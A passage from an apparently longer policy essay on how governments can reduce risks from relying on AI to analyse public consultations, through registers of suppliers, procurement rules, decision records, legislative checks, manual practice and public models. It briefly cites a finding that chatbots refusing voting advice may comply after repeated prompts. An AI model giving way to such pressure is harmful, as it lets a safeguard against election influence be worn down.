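The draft is broader for voters' chatbots and includes AI systems that ask about a person's views and recommend the closest party. A questionnaire with fixed scoring would not count as AI, so the rules would probably not cover a site that works like StemWijzer, the Dutch voting-advice website. This distinction is reasonable because anyone can repeat StemWijzer's calculation.

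General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The draft excludes those with "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections, such as a clear refusal to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy concludes in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool. It wants the Commission to say so explicitly and to define which safeguards are sufficient. The definition matters because NPR found that a chatbot that refuses at first may comply after a few more prompts. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

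The draft also leaves out AI that only recognises and counts marks on ballots, treating it as a technical aid. The German constitutional court was much more worried about faulty counting software. The Act regulates product safety, so the duty to keep ballots that citizens can recount has to come from election law.

### Continuity rules for banks as a model for ministries

Article 14 applies to systems that are running. For what happens when a supplier fails or withdraws, a better model is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm to do the following:

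1. Keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and record which ones support critical or important functions.
2. Before signing a contract for such a function, assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies heavily on it or on companies connected to it.
3. Prepare and test a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or its service to customers.
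4. Test its continuity plans for critical functions at least once a year.

European regulators use the firms' registers to find suppliers that much of the financial system depends on, and they can supervise those suppliers directly. This part would be especially useful for AI. Each bank may have good reasons to choose a popular cloud provider, but only someone who sees all the contracts can tell how many banks would have to stop operating if that provider failed. GPS became a single point of failure in a similar way, through choices that were each reasonable.

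A government could adapt DORA for its ministries, which the regulation doesn't cover. Suppose 15 departments buy AI analysis from nine contractors, each with its own product, so there appears to be a healthy variety. If the contractors had to declare which model and cloud service they used, a central register might show that 12 departments relied on the same model. The government could then ask some of them to switch, or at least prepare for all 12 to fail together.

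The register would be cheap, since it needs a few staff and a standard form. Exit plans cost more because each has to name a replacement that staff have tested on the department's own tasks. When the US health department lost Claude in 2026, it asked staff to identify their dependencies only after announcing the removal, whereas a DORA-style register would already have listed them.

These rules mainly address what happens when an AI tool is unavailable, and would not reveal that a tool had left out an argument. An untested plan could even do harm if it made managers feel safe enough to dismiss the remaining analysts, as Sagan feared.

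### Conditions governments could set when they buy AI

Public bodies can also protect themselves through their purchasing rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend four such measures in their working draft. Governments have tried parts of them, but the draft does not present them as an established system.

**Several suppliers.** Purchasing rules would require common technical standards and portable data, so that an agency could replace one model with another without rebuilding its software. The main argument for this is political. If one family of models serves every public institution, its training and safety filters standardise how officials frame arguments and which claims they treat as legitimate. Using several suppliers also lets agencies keep working when one becomes unavailable, as some US agencies found in 2026. The main drawback is that agencies must test every task on more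 than one model.

**Comparison between models.** An agency would give several models the same material, examine where they disagree and repeat the tests periodically with newer models. Consult sorted the water commission's 50,000 responses for £240, so running a second model costs little. Officials' time costs more. If two models disagreed on a tenth of those responses, officials would need about 26 hours to look at them all, at 19 seconds each. Comparison is good at exposing a fault in one company's model but often misses mistakes that all the models make.

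AI systems would keep **decision records** of their inputs, the model version and instructions, the sources they retrieved, the intermediate steps and how uncertain the results were. For a consultation, the record should also include the list of themes before and after officials edited it. Someone whose objection was missing from the final report could then ask which theme their reply was assigned to, and an auditor could see whether the tool or an official had removed that theme.

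Such a record should not rely on the model's explanation of its answer, which may not match how it reached that answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want officials to test how changes to the input affect the output. An auditor could delete the sentence about rural buses from a reply and see whether the tool still files the reply under "rural transport". Britain already publishes transparency records for tools such as Consult, but these describe the tool in general, not how it handled a particular reply. Full records would cost little to store, though they would contain personal information that the government has to protect.

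**Thresholds.** Under a proposal for "Institutional Safety Levels", each institution would decide in advance which uses of AI require extra safeguards. The proposal compares these levels to the thresholds AI companies set for dangerous abilities in their own models. In its example, a court that moves from using AI for internal research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a person approve each decision and offer an appeal. Uses with greater impact, such as drafting legally binding text, would need an outside audit or permission beforehand.

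A ministry could set similar levels for consultations:

| What the AI does | Possible minimum safeguard |
|---|---|
| Finds identical campaign letters | Officials spot-check the matches |
| Sorts replies under themes that officials wrote | Stored records and a blind check of a random sample |
| Writes the themes or the summary that ministers read | The same, plus public disclosure and a named official who answers for the summary |
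| Recommends a decision | The same, plus an outside audit before use |

Basing safeguards on what the AI does in an institution, rather than on whether an election is involved, would cover the gap in the AI Act. But a ministry could move up a level without anyone deciding that it should. For example, if a busy minister stops reading the officials' report and reads only the AI's draft, the AI gains influence even though the software hasn't changed. Someone outside the team would therefore need to review each tool's level regularly. The paper acknowledges that AI abilities are hard to measure, so it advises choosing the stricter safeguard in doubtful cases and giving the public a say in where the thresholds lie.

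Purchasing rules don't help when officials get an AI tool without a formal purchase. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports that many AI tools in American cities, including free services such as ChatGPT, cheap subscriptions and donated software, never went through competitive tender because they cost too little. One procurement director explained that the cost thresholds are meant to identify the riskiest projects. But price is a poor guide to the risk of AI analysis, since a free chatbot can write the summary that decides a planning dispute. The duty to keep records or run a blind check should depend on how officials use a tool, regardless of its price.

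### Research services that work for legislatures

A legislature can properly question a ministry's summary only if someone on its own side can read the evidence. For technical subjects, the US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972. By the 1990s it had roughly 140 staff and cost about $20 million a year. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 during a drive to cut spending. Critics said it duplicated work available elsewhere, the complaint Landau had tried to answer.

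Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the final budget did not include the money. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that now does some of the same work. Britain's Parliament has had a small office of its own, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989.

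These offices advise on science and technology and were not designed to check summaries of public opinion, but they could do so with little extra work. For a major consultation, two researchers could each spend about a day on the blind check of 300 random replies described earlier.

Because these researchers answer to the legislature, their check would protect against steering by the government as well as honest mistakes. It would be much less useful if they used the same AI model as the ministry. They would also need access to the original replies, which a government may be reluctant to share when the summary is politically convenient.

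### Regular work without AI and switch-off exercises

Ministries can keep their staff in practice by having them do some analyses entirely by hand, much as American regulators encourage airline pilots to fly manually. This mainly addresses the loss of skill. If staff do the work before seeing any AI output, their results can also be used to check the AI's independently.

Analysing some consultations without AI would take little staff time compared with what AI is expected to save. Suppose British officials analysed 30 consultations a year this way, about one in 20, and each had 2,000 replies. At 100 replies a day, the work would take 600 working days, less than 1 per cent of the 75,000 days a year that the government hopes to save with Consult. New recruits should do much of the reading because they have had the least practice.

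Officials should choose these consultations at random from those of a manageable size. Otherwise, busy departments would pick the easiest ones, and staff practising on those replies would learn little about difficult cases.

A switch-off exercise tests whether an organisation can carry on when it loses the system in the middle of a job. Landau and Chisholm describe a similar idea from American military advisers in the 1950s, who concluded that electronic equipment had become too complex for designers to foresee every weakness, so engineers should make it fail in tests and then fix what went wrong. Netflix later applied the principle to its own systems with a program that shuts down servers at random during working hours.

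A ministry manager might cut off the AI tool for three days halfway through a real consultation. The team would have to find the original replies, retrieve the approved list of themes, start reading by hand and move the rest of the work to a second model. An observer would record how long each step took and what was missing. For a team of six, the exercise would take 18 person-days, though much of that time would go on analysis the ministry needed anyway.

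A discussion around a table would be cheaper than a live test but would miss practical faults. On election night in 2000, ABC believed that a second vote count was feeding into its projections, but nobody had connected the two. A discussion beforehand might only have confirmed that belief, while a live test would have exposed the fault. It also matters that the test is a surprise, because a team that knows the date can download everything it needs the day before.

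US agencies went through an unplanned exercise of this kind when they lost access to Claude in February 2026, but it produced little evidence about their fallbacks. To learn from a planned exercise, an agency should decide beforehand what to measure, such as how many replies readers read each day and how many known arguments they find.

### Publicly owned models

Governments can also reduce their dependence on foreign companies by funding their own language models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model that anyone may download and use. They also published the training code and documented the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't do. Outsiders can test whether the model favours one view and, if it does, use the code and documentation to investigate why.

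A ministry pays no licence fee for Apertus, but it needs either computers and specialists to run the model or a local company to run it. Developing the model and keeping it up to date costs more. Switzerland already had a powerful public supercomputer, which many countries lack. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that in a group of countries with a common language or political ties, one capable member could adapt an open model for the rest.

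Public models protect against a foreign supplier that withdraws access or changes a model's behaviour. They offer less protection against the government that pays for them, which could influence what they favour or leave out. One response is to let citizens help write the models' guiding principles. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of the public drafted such principles. The resulting models showed less bias than models that followed a developer's principles, and were about as safe.

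Apertus was less capable than the leading commercial models when it appeared. That may not matter for sorting replies into an approved list of themes, but a ministry would have to test the model on its own material to find out. If every department adopts a national model, the same errors could again affect all of them. It would be more useful as a second system alongside a commercial one, particularly if its developers trained it on different text. Officials would still need to read a sample of the replies themselves.
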